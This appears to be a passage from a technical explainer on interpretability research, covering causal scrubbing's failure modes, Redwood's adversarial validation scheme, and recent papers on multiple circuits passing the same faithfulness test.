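It is debatable whether the original explanation deserved to fail. In the comments on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris had little sympathy for the complaint that the method is too strict. He argued that if a hypothesis permits a swap and the swap ruins the output, it is hard to see how the hypothesis could be true. This is fair to a hypothesis that explicitly permits separate draws, but less fair to an informal explanation that leaves open whether the draws are separate. In that case, the researcher should report the result for both kinds of draw.

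An explanation can also fail because small errors accumulate. In the example of the parenthesis classifier, an error rate of 2% per position gave a 55% chance of a false alarm over 40 separate draws. The chance is 10% with 5 draws and 33% with 20. To keep it at 5% over 40 draws, each description could be wrong only about 0.13% of the time. A researcher can recognize the problem by gradually increasing the number of positions drawn separately. If the damage grows steadily with that number, many small inaccuracies are probably responsible. If it appears suddenly when one position is added, the description of that position is probably wrong. In a network that averages over positions, the same small errors would mostly cancel, so the low score partly reflects how the network combines its evidence.

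### Letting an opponent revise the explanation

Redwood had hoped to use causal scrubbing like a proof checker in mathematics, but concluded that this doesn't work. It suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. Because an argument for an explanation may look good until someone adds a fact that overturns it, Redwood proposed adversarial validation, in which an opponent adds detail to a hypothesis. If the score then changes a lot, the hypothesis left out something important.

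The scheme needs a way to join two hypotheses. The joined hypothesis permits a swap only if both originals permit it. Suppose that under one hypothesis a node checks whether a digit is above 3, and under another it checks whether the digit is odd. If the reference digit is 5, the first permits sources with digits from 4 to 9, and the second permits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The joined hypothesis permits only 5, 7 and 9, as would a hypothesis that the node stores both answers.

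| False or incomplete hypothesis | Opponent's addition | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one head, omits the negative one | Keep the negative head's real activation | Logit difference 3 | 2 |
| Treats two halves of the interference as unrelated | Take both halves from the same input | Loss 2 | 4 |
| Network knows the answers on HARD | Source must have the same setting | 2.625 points | 0.25 points |
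| Graph returns the second bit | Keep the first bit when the second is 1 | Error 0.5 | 0.75 |

The additions don't have to form a complete explanation. In the first row, the opponent exposes the problem by restoring only one of the two omitted heads. Restoring both would return the logit difference to 3 and hide the problem.

However, joining hypotheses can't expose the false claim about the sum that is 2 too high. No matter how the opponent groups the inputs, the replacements in each group have the same mix of 1 and −1 as the values they replace, so the average error stays at 2. A commenter suggested a harsher test, which uses the single worst permitted source every time. If the experimenter always uses 1 as the last number, the error is 2 on lists that already end in 1 and 4 on the others, for an average of 3. But such a measure is probably less informative about how wrong a hypothesis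 is, as one of the study's authors noted about looking only at the worst result.

Redwood also left a more basic problem unsolved. The opponent may want to rewrite the network's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, for instance because the two graphs have different shapes and cannot be combined. Researchers routinely rely on such rewrites, so forbidding them would weaken the test considerably. The Alignment Research Center, which came up with many of the ideas behind the scheme, had worked on essentially this problem without solving it.

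Redwood also had no settled way to reward specific explanations, though it considered limiting how much a hypothesis could reduce the randomness of the swaps. It expected that, by default, people would be unable to understand the explanations this process produced.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Two different explanations can both pass, even if the test has no mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A alone gives the right output on every input when B is switched off, and B alone does the same when A is switched off. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't rule out either explanation, because the two circuits are the same size.

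Changing one node at a time shows which explanation is correct. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets B to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only A predicts 0. Only the explanation with both nodes predicts the result of every such change. Resampling would also reject the smaller circuits. If inputs 0 and 1 are equally likely and B's value comes from a random input, A alone gives the right output only 75% of the time.

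*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness for circuits in language models. A model's circuits are non-unique on a task if at least two different circuits perform within a small tolerance of the full model, and strongly non-unique if those two also share few edges. Small networks make it possible to check every candidate. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained on simple logical functions and found several circuits without errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network.

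A faithfulness score may not identify the best candidate either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each search method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, and compared circuits of the same size found by the same method. In some comparisons, the circuit with the better score behaved worse on held-out data, so a researcher who trusted the score would have rejected the better circuit. Testing the final candidates on inputs not used in the search or the selection would help to catch this.

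*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence from circuits changes when researchers make different but equally defensible choices in their analysis. It also discusses the main objection to measuring this, which is that many subgraphs may do the same job. If so, a search may return a different subgraph each time, and a claim that changes between searches only shows which subgraph each search found. The word-frequency experiments support this objection, since edges found with one group of words worked almost as well on the others.

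When several different circuits pass the test, the result supports claims about the overall computation better than claims about particular parts. A researcher can still conclude that a model copies a word from earlier in the text if every passing circuit does so. But if an edge appears in only half of those circuits, the test gives no reason to call it part of the mechanism, even if the published circuit includes it.
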